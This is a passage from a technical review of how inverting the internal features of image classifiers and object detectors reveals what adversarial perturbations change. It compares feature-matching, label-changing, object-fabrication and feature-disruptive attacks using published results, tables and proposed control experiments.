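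A fourth explanation is that deep layers ignore some of the image's content. The more a layer ignores, the more images near the source could match a given target. Rombach and colleagues looked for this effect in ResNet-101, using a one-step label attack that changed the predicted label from Siamese cat to mountain lion. They took the remainder v from the clean photograph, rather than drawing it at random, and decoded it with the attacked features, so any difference in the picture came from the attack's effect on the features. The decoded animal looked increasingly like a mountain lion over successive layers, and this change correlated strongly with how much each layer ignored.

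The correlation isn't conclusive, because receptive fields and the number of nonlinear steps also grow with depth. The attack was also of a different type, and the decoder can only produce natural images. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) describes the same trend without inversion. It plots attacked and clean features in two dimensions and finds that the attacked ones move steadily further from their correct class. Training may not be essential to these effects, since CaffeNet with random weights gives fairly similar distance ratios at some layers.

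### When the copy fails, or becomes visible

The attack on FC7 does not work on every network. Sabour and colleagues took a CaffeNet trained on ImageNet and retrained it to recognise photographic styles. They could still attack its class scores easily, but attacks on FC7 often stopped without getting close to the guide. They suspected that retraining had distorted the layer so that Euclidean distance there no longer measured similarity between objects. An inversion from such a layer might fail to show the target even when an attack one layer higher succeeds.

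Among small images, the attack worked on some handwritten digits and colour photographs, but others needed such a large budget that traces of the guide became visible in the attacked image. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) reports something similar for a classifier that compares an input's features with those of training images. Feature-matching attacks succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and on 70.0% of photographed house numbers with a budget of 0.1. The successful attacks altered some of the visible content. The choice of guide may have contributed, because each guide was the image from another class whose first-layer features were closest to the source's.

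If an attack has added part of the outline of an 8 to an image of a 3, an inversion that shows an 8 reveals nothing hidden. Before inverting the attacked image, it therefore helps to show it to people who don't know the target, to check whether they can already see the 8.

### Objects that a detector reports but nobody can see

A second set of inversions comes from object detection, in which a detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels the object. In *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) devised an attack that makes a detector report an object where there is none. They tested it on Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and on YOLOv5, which does both in one pass.

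The attack uses a guide photograph of, say, a cat. Instead of copying all of the guide's features, it minimises a weighted difference,

L = (1/HW) Σ ‖w_i · (v_i^adv − v_i^guide)‖²,

where v_i is the feature map of channel i, and H and W are its height and width. The weight w_i is the product of two numbers. One is the average effect of the channel on the detector's score for "cat" and is set to zero if that effect is negative. The other is the guide's own activation at each position, again set to zero if negative. The attack therefore concentrates on places where the guide is strongly active, in channels that favour the cat.

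With this weighting, an attack can succeed while leaving some of the source's features in place, which changes what its inversion should look like. Suppose one channel has three positions and a class weight of 1. The guide's features are (4, 0, 2) and the source's are (0, 5, 1), so the weights are (4, 0, 2). An attack that reaches (4, 5, 2) has reduced the loss to zero, although the source's activation of 5 is unchanged. The Euclidean distance to the guide has only fallen from 6.48 to 5, a ratio of 0.77. By the standards of the CaffeNet study, this attack would have made very little progress. Its inversion should show a cat together with whatever the 5 represents.

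Selective copying was also more effective. At a budget of 16 on Faster R-CNN, the attack succeeded in 42.1% of cases with the weights and 26.3% without them. So an inversion that shows the cat within the original scene doesn't mean the attack was weak here.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues inverted several layers of Faster R-CNN for two attacked images. They report that features of the target objects, a cat and a dog, gradually appear from shallow to deep layers. They take this as evidence that an attacker can deliberately change the feature space.

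The paper calls its method only "feature inversion", but the reference list identifies it as Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient search with hand-made penalties. This supports the interpretation, because those penalties cannot add a cat by themselves. The paper does not give the penalty weights or say which layer the attack targeted, so it is unclear whether the cat first appears at the attacked layer, as it would in CaffeNet, or elsewhere.

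### A comparison that would test the inference

The two inversions fit the CaffeNet pattern and extend it to another network and task. But they are weak evidence for a link between the picture and the detection, because the study describes no inversion of a failed attack.

The experiment on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, attacked 1,000 images towards eight target objects each. On Faster R-CNN, about 3,370 of these 8,000 attacks succeeded and 4,630 failed. The success rate was 55.7% for cats and 46.3% for dogs, so a cat attack and a dog attack picked at random would both succeed about a quarter of the time. On YOLOv5, 99.8% of attacks succeeded, but the published inversions are all from Faster R-CNN.

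The most direct test would be to invert both successful and failed attacks at the same budget, for example 50 of each, with the failures as the control. If the cat appeared only in the successes, the inversions would show something that matters to the detector's output. If it appeared equally often in both groups, the layer would contain cat-like features whether or not the detector reported a cat, and the outcome would depend on something the inversion doesn't show. In Faster R-CNN, an obvious candidate is the first stage, which might never propose the region containing the cat features.

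The results for different budgets make a second comparison possible. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on COCO.

| Budget (grey levels) | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 48.3 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 96.1 |
| 12 | 26.6 | 99.6 |
| 16 | 42.1 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 51.0 | 99.9 |

The success rate on Faster R-CNN rises by 15.5 points between budgets of 12 and 16, so at least 15.5% of the attacks fail at 12 and succeed at 16. Each of these attacks uses the same victim image, guide and detector at both budgets. Inverting the attacked images at both budgets would show whether the target becomes clearer when the detector starts to report it or was already there. The paper includes a suitable case, a photograph with a bird as the target, where the attack on Faster R-CNN fails at budgets of 4 and 8.

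A larger budget can make the target clearer for reasons unrelated to the detection, so the comparison across budgets is most useful alongside the comparison at equal budgets. Recording the detector's confidence would also help, because an attack counts as a success only if the confidence reaches 0.5, and near misses may look much like successes.

YOLOv5 would be useful for a third comparison because, at a budget of 8, the attack succeeds on 96.1% of images with YOLOv5 and 8.0% with Faster R-CNN. Zhang, Sun and colleagues conjecture that YOLOv5's features are easier to change. If so, inversions at this budget should show the target in YOLOv5 but not in Faster R-CNN. If both show it, the difference must arise later, when the detectors turn features into boxes.

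### Target outlines in the perturbation itself

The same study also computed universal perturbations, which are single patterns that the attacker adds unchanged to every image in a set. When the researchers stretched the range of these patterns from 32 grey levels to 255, they could recognise the general outlines of the targets: a bird, a cat, a person and a rider. They conclude that the attack had found the target's critical features in the guide.

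One might expect outlines like these in a perturbation that has to work on every image. Noise tailored to one photograph exploits that photograph's pattern of active units and loses much of its effect on other images, whereas a faint cat shape pushes the features towards "cat" on almost any background. The shape also works nearly as well as tailored noise on Faster R-CNN, where universal perturbations succeeded on 41.6% of COCO images and on 42.6% of 200 images that weren't used to compute them. On YOLOv5, using one pattern reduced success more, from 99.8% to 85.0%.

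The outlines make an inversion harder to interpret. In the panda example and the CaffeNet attacks, the perturbation looks like noise to a person. Sabour and colleagues saw no guide in any attacked image and little obvious structure in the differences from the source. In such cases, a cat in the inversion means that the network treats certain noise as it would treat a cat. If the perturbation already contains a faint cat, the same inversion may show only that the network is more sensitive to low contrast than people are. A pattern of 16 grey levels is not especially faint, since it is about a third of the typical deviation of 49 levels estimated earlier for CaffeNet's photographs.

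A smoothness penalty makes the ambiguity worse because it suppresses fine noise but not broad outlines. Such an outline should also be visible, at least faintly, in the shallow layers. A cat that is absent from a careful inversion of the first few layers but distinct in later ones is harder to attribute to an outline of this kind, although deep layers may also amplify a faint shape.

The two cases in the inversion figure may not be affected, because the outlines were reported for universal perturbations and the figure shows the attack's effect on individual victim images. A simple check for any attack is to add the perturbation to a plain grey image, stretch its contrast and ask people who don't know the target what they see. If they name the cat, a second version of the perturbation with its coarse shapes filtered out would show whether the fine noise alone still produces a detection and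 a cat in the inversion. Nobody appears to have published this check for the detector attack.

### Matched features in other systems

Attackers have copied features in many other networks, usually without turning the result back into a picture. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) altered photographs of 12 people so that a face-recognition network identified them as other people. Their target was often the average FC7 features of up to 50 images of the person they were imitating, rather than the features of a single photograph. They judged success by labels and distance thresholds.

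Averaged targets would be an interesting case for inversion, because they have no guide photograph for comparison and the average may not correspond to any real image. The attack also stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, so the features may remain some distance from the target. When the attackers aimed at the complete network, they did not succeed within 500 steps against 41 to 45 of roughly 2,620 identities, and these were largely the same identities for every attacker.

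Inversions of such attacks from 2025 and 2026 are harder to find. The diffusion decoder of Neukirch and colleagues could be applied to these attacks, with the precautions already described. Shu's source-grounded method is less suitable because the source image can influence the picture through the network's derivatives. In Shu's control experiments, keeping a feature but swapping the image that supplies the derivatives redirected the picture towards the new image.

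The best numbers for pictures made from matched features come from a transformer rather than a convolutional network. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked ImageBind, which converts images, text and sound into vectors in one shared space. A photograph of a dog should have a vector close to that of the words "a photo of a dog". The attack changes a photograph so that its vector approaches that of a different, randomly chosen label. A diffusion model then generates an image from the changed photograph's vector, and a separate classifier labels the generated image.

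The table gives the share of images that the separate classifier assigned to each label, with a budget of 16 grey levels.

| Image given to the classifier | Original label | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 85% | 0% |
| Attacked photograph | 77% | 0% |
| Generated from the clean photograph's vector | 42% | 0% |
| Generated from the attacked photograph's vector | 0% | 64% |

The separate classifier still classifies the attacked photographs like their originals, so the target content in the generated images did not come from anything that classifier could detect in the pixels. The target also appears more reliably than the original object does in images generated from clean vectors, probably because the attack produces a much closer match to the label's text (cosine similarity 0.96) than a real photograph has with its own correct label (0.29).

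A weaker version of the attack comes close to providing the comparison that is missing for detectors. The attacker could only submit images and see the resulting vectors, and the search stopped once it had fooled a classifier that picks the label with the nearest text vector. The search succeeded for 98% of images, with a typical similarity of 0.26, but the pictures generated from these vectors almost never showed the target. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues let the search continue until the similarity reached 0.37, the target appeared in 38% of the pictures.

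The predicted label changed well before the picture did. Similarity to the label's text doesn't explain the gap by itself. Clean photographs had about the same similarity to their own labels, 0.29, yet the generator drew the right object for 42% of them. The rest of the vector must matter too, and in a barely successful attack much of it may still encode the original or nothing in particular.

The experiment is a limited guide to convolutional layers because it used only the encoder's final output, so it can't show how the target emerges with depth. The generator also often drew the wrong object even for clean images. Still, the experiment shows that a single type of attack can change the label without making the target visible in the inversion, depending on how long the attack continues. The corresponding risk for a detector is that inversions would show a clear cat for a few strong attacks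 but not for many attacks that only just succeed.

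## When the attack changes the label or disrupts the features: the original persists or vanishes

Label attacks and feature-disrupting attacks have no guide image, so the main question about their inversions is how much of the clean source remains. Ganeshan and colleagues compared the two and found that the source persists after a label attack but vanishes after a feature-disrupting one.

### One photograph, two attacks

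Their label attacks all use PGD, in three versions that differ in what they optimise:

- The most-likely version raises the classification error for the class the network originally predicted.
- The margin version raises the best score among the other classes relative to the original class's score.
- The least-likely version lowers the error for the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

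Ganeshan and colleagues inverted the features with Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient search, using Laplacian-pyramid gradient normalisation. In VGG-16, they inverted the three convolutions of the last group (conv5-1, conv5-2 and conv5-3) and the pooling layer that follows (pool5). In Inception-V3, they inverted Mixed7b, the second-last block, whose output still has an 8 × 8 grid of positions.

After a least-likely PGD attack on VGG-16, the inversions closely resembled those of the clean image at all four layers. After the Feature Disruptive Attack, the inversions from the later layers had lost most of the original content. The Inception-V3 inversions showed the same difference between the two attacks.

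The least-likely version is the best test. The other two often change the label to a similar class, such as from a hound to a terrier, and a blurred inversion could pass for either dog. The least likely class usually looks nothing like the source, so it is much easier to tell that it is absent from the inversion. The attack still succeeded, because the network's label changed, but someone who inverted only conv5-3 and saw the original scene could easily miss that change.

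The pictures cover only one photograph for each network, and the main paper gives no feature error for them. They do show that the same search recovered the clean baseline, which not every inversion does. When Engstrom and colleagues inverted a standard network's features from random noise without an image prior, even clean photographs gave no meaningful picture.

### What it takes to change a label

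The gap between the scores for "panda" and "gibbon" depends only on the features' position along a single direction, w_gibbon − w_panda. If "panda" leads by g, the shortest move that closes the gap has length

g / ‖w_gibbon − w_panda‖.

Suppose g is 10, the norm in the denominator is 2 and the feature vector has length 50. A move of 5 is then enough. If the move is at right angles to the feature vector, the cosine distance between the old and new features is 1 − 50/√(50² + 5²), or about 0.005. Nearly everything else the features encode could stay the same.

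ResNet-152 computes 1,000 class scores from 2,048 features, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. Changes in those directions do not help a label attack. Sabour and colleagues make the related point that each label covers a large, possibly unbounded region of feature space, so it may not be surprising that classification is easy to disrupt.

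The geometry explains how the source can survive a label attack but doesn't guarantee that it will. An attacker can change only the pixels, and each pixel affects many features. PGD also keeps perturbing the image after the label has changed. Just before ResNet-152's last layer, the three PGD versions moved the features by average cosine distances of 0.37 to 0.60, around a hundred times the distance in the example.

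The class scores give some idea of what survives the attack. Ganeshan and colleagues ranked all 1,000 classes by probability before and after each attack, and recorded how far the original class fell and where the newly predicted class had ranked before. The table gives averages over the misclassified images in a set of 5,000, for attacks limited to 4 grey levels and five steps.

| Network and measure | PGD, most likely | PGD, margin | PGD, least likely | Disruptive |
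|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152: label changed | 99.5% | 99.6% | 88.2% | 97.7% |
| ResNet-152: original class's new rank | 247 | 22 | 90 | 380 |
| ResNet-152: new class's old rank | 21 | 5 | 594 | 413 |
| Inception-V3: label changed | 99.2% | 99.1% | 89.1% | 99.8% |
| Inception-V3: original class's new rank | 525 | 64 | 92 | 669 |
| Inception-V3: new class's old rank | 62 | 22 | 599 | 550 |

A class picked at random would rank about 500th on average. After the least-likely attack, the original class still ranks around 90th in both networks, so the scores retain clear evidence of the source.

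The most-likely attack on Inception-V3 pushes the original class down to 525th, about where a random ranking would put it, yet the published PGD inversion from Mixed7b looks like the clean one. The comparison is loose because the paper doesn't specify which version of PGD produced that inversion. But the two results are compatible if the attack mainly changes the directions that determine the original class's score and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

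### How many active units remain the same

Sabour and colleagues provide layer-by-layer evidence from CaffeNet, where they measured the overlap of active units between the source and the attacked image.

| Layer | Overlap with source after label attack | Overlap with source after feature-matching attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 94% | 78% |
| Conv3 | 85% | 60% |
| Conv5 | 70% | 33% |
| FC7 | 39% | 12% |

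If two images each activated a random fifth of a layer's units, 4% of the units would be active for both and 36% for at least one, an overlap of 11%. The 12% overlap for feature matching at FC7 is therefore about what one might expect from unrelated images if the layer is roughly that sparse, while the 39% for label attacks is well above it.

In the convolutional layers, neither attack changed the proportion of active units by more than about two percentage points. Feature matching therefore replaced many of the source's active units with others instead of simply adding to them.

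The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the attacks' different aims. The label attack in this experiment searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the chosen wrong label, whereas the feature-matching attack can change the image up to the maximum allowed amount. A fairer test would use perturbations of the same size for both attacks.

The features of a label attack also do not lie among those of the new class. Sabour and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model around the attacked image's nearest neighbour at FC7. The model described label attacks poorly, although a similar one had worked well for feature matching. An inversion might therefore fail to show the target even at FC7, where much of the source's activity has disappeared.

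A label attack also leaves room for further change in the inner layers. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, take the change that an existing attack makes at one layer,

Δ′ = φ(x′) − φ(x),

where x is the source and x′ the attacked image. They then look for a new image x″, under the same pixel limit, that makes the dot product of φ(x″) − φ(x) with Δ′ as large as possible. This pushes the features further in roughly the same direction.

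Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Applied to a momentum-based label attack on ResNet18, the method lowered the accuracy of another network, DenseNet121, from 35.1% to 30.4%. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 5.7% to 11.3%, so the new attack fooled it slightly less often. How much an attack changes an inner layer is therefore partly separate from how often it changes the label. They did not invert any features, but their method would suit an experiment on how far the features must move before the original disappears from the inverted image.

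### How the disruptive attack removes the source

At each position in a layer, the Feature Disruptive Attack takes the mean of the clean image's activations across all channels and treats the activations above this mean as support for the current prediction. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that some strong activations may not support it, but they found the approximation usable. The attack then raises

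L = log D(activations that were below the mean) − log D(activations that were above it),

where D is the Euclidean length of a group of activations over the whole layer. It adds up L for every nonlinearity in the network and keeps the original division into strong and weak activations throughout.

For example, a position with four channels might have clean activations (8, 2, 0, 2). Their mean is 3, so only the first channel counts as support. The other three form the weak group, which has length √(2² + 0² + 2²) = 2.83, so L is log(2.83/8) = −1.04. If the attack changes the activations to (2, 5, 4, 3), the weak group's length rises to 7.07 while the strong activation falls to 2, and L becomes 1.26. Most of the activation is now in channels that were weak or inactive for the clean image.

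Because the objective includes the layers that Ganeshan and colleagues inverted, the disappearance of the source from those pictures is partly built in.

After a disruptive attack, the network predicts a class that typically ranked 413th on ResNet-152 and 550th on Inception-V3 before the attack. Ganeshan and colleagues report that the original disappears from their inversions, but they don't report that an object of the new class appears. The disappearance of the original therefore doesn't show that the features now describe the predicted class.

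The picture alone also can't show how the source was lost. Strengthening many weak activations may produce a combination that no smooth image can match. The search would then return something unrecognisable even if the features still contained traces of the source. A much higher feature error than for the clean image would suggest this explanation.

On Inception-V3, the original class falls to an average rank of 669, below the 500 expected by chance, so the scores reflect evidence against that class and not just a lack of evidence for it. The effect is weaker on a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that encourages similar scores for clean and attacked images. There, the disruptive attack with a budget of 16 moved the original class to an average rank of 241, while most-likely PGD moved it to 302. This reverses the usual ordering of the two attacks, so it would be worth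 inverting the features from both on that network.

### When the distances disagree with the pictures

The next table gives Ganeshan and colleagues' cosine and rank-based distances between clean and attacked features just before the last layer, this time with a budget of 8.

| Network and distance | PGD, most likely | PGD, margin | PGD, least likely | Disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152: cosine | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
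| ResNet-152: rank-based | 15.0 | 13.6 | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| Inception-V3: cosine | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Inception-V3: rank-based | 16.1 | 15.0 | 17.4 | 19.0 |

On ResNet-152, the disruptive attack moves the features much further than any label attack. On Inception-V3, its cosine distance is only 0.04 above that of most-likely PGD, a much smaller gap than the pictures would lead one to expect. The inversion for most-likely PGD looks much like the clean one, while the inversion for the disruptive attack shows nothing of the original.

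The difference in layers may explain some of the discrepancy. The pictures come from Mixed7b, but the distances are measured after another block of convolutions and an average over all positions. An attack can leave the scene fairly intact at Mixed7b and still change the features greatly by the time they reach the classifier. The distances are also averages over 1,000 images, while the pictures show only one.

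Cosine distances are also hard to judge without a reference. In the four-channel example, the distance between (8, 2, 0, 2) and (2, 5, 4, 3) is only 0.49, even though the dominant channel has become the weakest. The cosine distance between features that are never negative can't exceed 1, and two unrelated photographs usually share enough activity to stay well below that. Comparing 0.51 with the typical distance between unrelated photographs at the same layer would show whether it is a moderate change or close to a complete one.

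### What a captioning system can still use

A more practical test is whether another system can still use the features. Ganeshan and colleagues used Show-and-Tell, which writes captions from the features of an Inception-V3 network. They optimised the perturbations on the ordinary ImageNet version of Inception-V3 and gave the attacked images to the captioning system, whose copy of the network had been trained for two million more steps.

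CIDEr and BLEU-1 compare a caption's wording with that of captions people wrote. CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases, while BLEU-1 counts matching single words. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the captions mention.

| Measure | Clean | PGD, most likely | PGD, least likely | Disruptive | White noise as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 103.2 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
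| SPICE | 18.1 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| BLEU-1 | 71.6 | 57.0 | 55.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

The noise column is a baseline, since a caption can match some common words by luck. White noise gets a BLEU-1 score of 37.6, so 39.8 after the disruptive attack is barely above the score for noise. If CIDEr is rescaled so that noise is 0% and the clean image is 100%, the score is about 45% after either PGD attack and 2% after the disruptive attack.

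The captions and inversions both show that the disruptive attack leaves almost nothing usable. PGD cuts the caption score by more than half while the inversion looks nearly unchanged, so an inversion can look intact even after a large loss of usable content.

The score can't distinguish an attack that erases the source from one that adds something competing with it. If the features still contained evidence of a panda but also strong evidence of a bus, the system might write about a bus. Ganeshan and colleagues suggest that PGD may only change the features to support a similar class, which would also lower the score.

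Some of the content may survive PGD because the attack didn't transfer fully to the retrained copy. When the attacks could use the captioning system's own weights, CIDEr fell from 94.9 to 31.7 after most-likely PGD and to 4.1 after the disruptive attack. On the same noise-to-clean scale, PGD leaves about 31%, so the source loses more of its usable content but doesn't vanish. An attack designed for captioning systems lowered CIDEr to 10.8.

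Style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture, showed a similar contrast between the attacks. Images attacked with PGD kept their structure and worked as well as clean ones. The disruptive attack severely damaged the result, even though its perturbation was not designed for style transfer.

This is weaker confirmation than the captions. The method, by Gatys and colleagues, searches for an image that matches both the photograph's deep features and the style picture's statistics. That makes it very similar to feature inversion, so it may miss the same things. It also produced only examples to judge by eye, without scores.

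Ganeshan and colleagues also attacked a network that transfers style in a single pass. The usual form of PGD could not attack this network, because it has no class scores to optimise. The disruptive attack needs only inner activations, and it damaged the network's output.

### Inversions closer to the output

Sabour and colleagues found that the overlap after a label attack falls from 70% at Conv5 to 39% at FC7. The VGG-16 inversions stop at pool5, just before the fully connected layers, so they miss the part of the network where we might expect a label attack to have its largest effect. Two later studies inverted features nearer the output and found more change.

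In an experiment by Rombach and colleagues, a Siamese cat looked more like a mountain lion when decoded from deeper layers. This appears to contradict the VGG-16 result, but their decoder also drew on the clean photograph for whatever the features did not determine. A pose or background that the decoded image shares with the source may therefore not be evidence of what the attacked features retain.

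The two classes were also similar, so a fairly small change in the features might have been enough to turn one cat into the other. The result is evidence that a label attack can move features towards the new class, but not that the source has disappeared from them.

*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) inverts the 1,000 class scores that are fed into the softmax. The source image is least likely to survive in these scores, because a label attack optimises them directly. A GAN generates a 64 × 64 pixel image from the scores and 120 random numbers. A second network evaluates whether the image looks natural and whether it fits the scores.

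The experiment used the one-step fast gradient sign method on two versions of ResNet-152. In the adversarially trained version, reconstructions of attacked images were about as faithful as those of clean ones. In the standard version, some content changed. A fire engine, for example, changed colour and shape and no longer looked like one. The paper describes no recognisable object of the new class, so the original had partly vanished without a clear replacement.

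The same scores gave faithful reconstructions of photographs that the adversarially trained network had misclassified without any attack. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that such errors come from badly placed class boundaries rather than from a wrong description of the image. This fits the geometric argument above that the scores can describe a scene well even when the wrong class has the highest score.

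There are reasons to interpret the fire engine cautiously. The perturbation limit was 0.1, about 25 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is far larger than in most of the experiments above. The decoder is also less reliable for the standard network. When Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions of correctly classified clean images back through that network, only 49.3% received the original class. Changing the random numbers also altered these reconstructions more than those from the adversarially trained network, and in describing the attack experiment, the researchers don't say whether they used the same numbers for the clean and attacked versions.

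### Separating the source's channels from the attacker's

If attacked features contain both the source and signs of the new class, it should be possible to picture them separately. Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried this at the last convolutional layer of adversarially trained networks. Their method has four steps:

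1. Add random noise to each channel of a clean image's features, with a separate strength for each channel.
2. Adjust the strengths so that the network still predicts the correct class, with a penalty that keeps the noisy features similar to the originals.
3. Call a channel robust if it tolerates noise above a threshold, and non-robust otherwise.
4. Apply the same division to the attacked image, setting one group of channels to zero at a time.

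On CIFAR-10, the PGD attack reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 79.7% to 44.7%. Accuracy on the attacked images was 99.4% with only the robust channels and 20.6% with only the non-robust channels. Pictures made from the non-robust channels resembled the class the network wrongly predicted. Kim and colleagues conclude that these channels are closely tied to the adversarial prediction.

This would explain how an inversion of the whole layer could show the source image while the network assigns a different label. A minority of channels might determine the label but have little effect on the inverted image. However, Kim and colleagues used feature visualisation rather than the standard inversion search, and their result is hard to apply to ordinary networks because the ones they studied were adversarially trained.

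A more serious problem with the accuracy figures is that step 2 uses the correct label. Even on clean images, keeping only the robust channels raised accuracy from 79.7% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.0% to 83.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. Removing channels can't add information about the image, so using the label to choose them must itself steer the network towards the right answer. The 99.4% after PGD is therefore poor evidence that the attacked features still contain the source.

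A simple control would be to apply the channel selection made for one image to the features of an unrelated photograph. If the network then predicted the first image's class, the label would be coming from the selection. If it predicted the photograph's own class, that would be much stronger evidence that the robust channels of an attacked image preserve its source.

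## How inverted features mislead

Inverted features can give several false impressions, some of which remain even when the search matches the features almost perfectly.

### Many images share the same features

In a plain convolutional network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so the set of pre-images can grow with depth but never shrink. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed the same photographs several times from each deep layer, the deformations grew with depth. The duplicated and displaced flamingo parts described earlier are an example. Similar distortions in a deep reconstruction of an attacked bird image therefore do not show that the attack caused damage.

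Without an image prior, a search can return much stranger pre-images. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call them model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart. They inverted 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories, from several layers of ten networks that recognise objects. Each search started from noise and ran for 24,000 steps. People then saw a picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 category icons.

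Recognition fell with depth, and in the last layers it was close to chance (one in 16). The wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Yet the networks assigned these pictures to the right category.

Feather and colleagues also tried Mahendran and Vedaldi's two penalties on AlexNet, again increasing the penalty weight with depth. People recognised more of the inversions, but still far fewer than they did natural photographs. All of these were inversions of clean images, so if the FC7 inversion of an attacked panda image shows no panda, the attack may not have removed any information about the panda.

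Using an automatic classifier doesn't avoid this problem. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and tended to fail on the same ones as people. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

An image prior would reject metamers that look like noise, but Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced metamers that look natural. They built an invertible classifier that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the rest play no part in the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph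 but had exactly the class scores of the first.

This classifier did slightly better on ImageNet than ResNet-18, with an error of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient search on ResNet-152, with no limit on how far the pixels could change, gave similar results with approximately matching scores.

A natural-looking picture of a lorry can have a panda's class scores, so an image prior can't always determine which object appears in an inversion from the last layer. The paper's abstract refers more broadly to hidden activations, but the ImageNet experiments hold only the final scores fixed. They don't show that an image can vary as much when its Conv3 or Pool5 features are held fixed.

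A successful feature-matching attack is an example of the same problem. An attacked panda looks almost the same as its source, but its features are very different from the source's and nearly match those of the gibbon guide, which is a very different picture. Jacobsen and colleagues connect ordinary adversarial examples with excessive invariance by changing which image the attacked one is compared with.

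Adversarial training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. People recognised late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, though still less often than natural photographs. But Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that such training can make a classifier more vulnerable to changes that alter what an image shows but not the prediction. The two findings may be compatible. A network that learns to ignore every change below a certain size will also ignore the few small changes that turn one object into another, and a search that starts from noise may rarely find those changes.

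Another remedy is to match the features of several networks at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but reports that a search that switches between networks every few iterations produces natural-looking, recognisable ones. The method suits clean photographs better than attacked ones. If an attack fools only one network in the group, the others still have panda-like features and will pull the reconstruction towards a panda, even if the attacked network's features describe something else.

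### One reconstruction is one sample

The pre-image that a search returns depends partly on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers from the usual gradient search with images from a gradient-free search, both meant to find images the network treats as equivalent to a reference photograph. The gradient-free images were further from the photograph at every layer, yet in the late layers of a standard network, other networks classified them much more accurately than the metamers. An illegible picture from a gradient search is therefore poor evidence that no legible image would match the same features. The observers in this comparison were networks, so people might not see the same difference.

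Repeating the search helps only up to a point. If half of the pictures a search returns showed a gibbon, five independent runs would all show one about 3% of the time. Five gibbons in a row are therefore good evidence about what this search returns with this prior, but weak evidence about pre-images that it seldom or never reaches. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that gradient searches need not sample the set of pre-images evenly.

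A more demanding test, proposed here but not established practice, would look for a smooth panda that matches the attacked features as closely as the gibbon produced by inversion. To find one, one can repeat the search with an extra penalty for differing from a blurred copy of the panda. If the search succeeds, the features don't determine which animal appears. As a control, one can run the same search on the features of a real gibbon photograph. If a panda fits those equally well, the layer can't separate the two animals at this level of error, with or without an attack.

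### Copying features doesn't require learned features

A guide-like inversion does not necessarily prove that the attack has inserted the meaning of "gibbon" into the network. An experiment by Sabour and colleagues gives a reason for caution. They ran their feature-matching attack on untrained copies of CaffeNet. One copy had ordinary random weights, and another had random weights adjusted to be orthonormal, which roughly means that the filters in a layer don't overlap and have equal strength.

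The table gives the average distance ratio at a budget of 10 grey levels. A perfect copy of the guide would have a ratio of 0.

| Layer attacked | Trained | Orthonormal random | Plain random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Norm2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FC7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

At FC7, the attack came as close to the guide in the orthonormal random network as in the trained one. Plain random weights made the attack harder, but that difference disappeared at a budget of 25, where the ratios were 0.04 for plain random weights and 0.05 for trained ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's structure may be a significant reason these attacks exist.

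In a random network, the guide's features are a scrambled record of its pixels, and the attack reproduces those features. A low distance ratio is therefore not evidence that the attack exploited anything the network had learned about objects. The ratio also does not measure how far the features moved in absolute terms. If a random network gives all photographs rather similar features, a small movement can cover most of the distance between two of them.

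Training makes FC7 features useful for telling classes apart, so the result doesn't imply that the trained network's features are meaningless. Copying the FC7 features of a gibbon image nearly always produces the label "gibbon" in the trained network. Matching the features equally closely in an untrained network doesn't have this effect.

Sabour and colleagues didn't report inversions from the random networks, but these would make a useful control. If an attack and inversion on an untrained copy also produced a recognisable gibbon, the gibbon would show only that the attack had copied the features of one photograph, the guide. When the inverted image is the only evidence, "guide-like features" is a safer description than "target-object semantics". The latter needs further evidence, such as features that are also closer to those of other gibbon photographs, or a probe that identifies the class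 at a layer the attack did not target.

### What a layer contains and what the network uses

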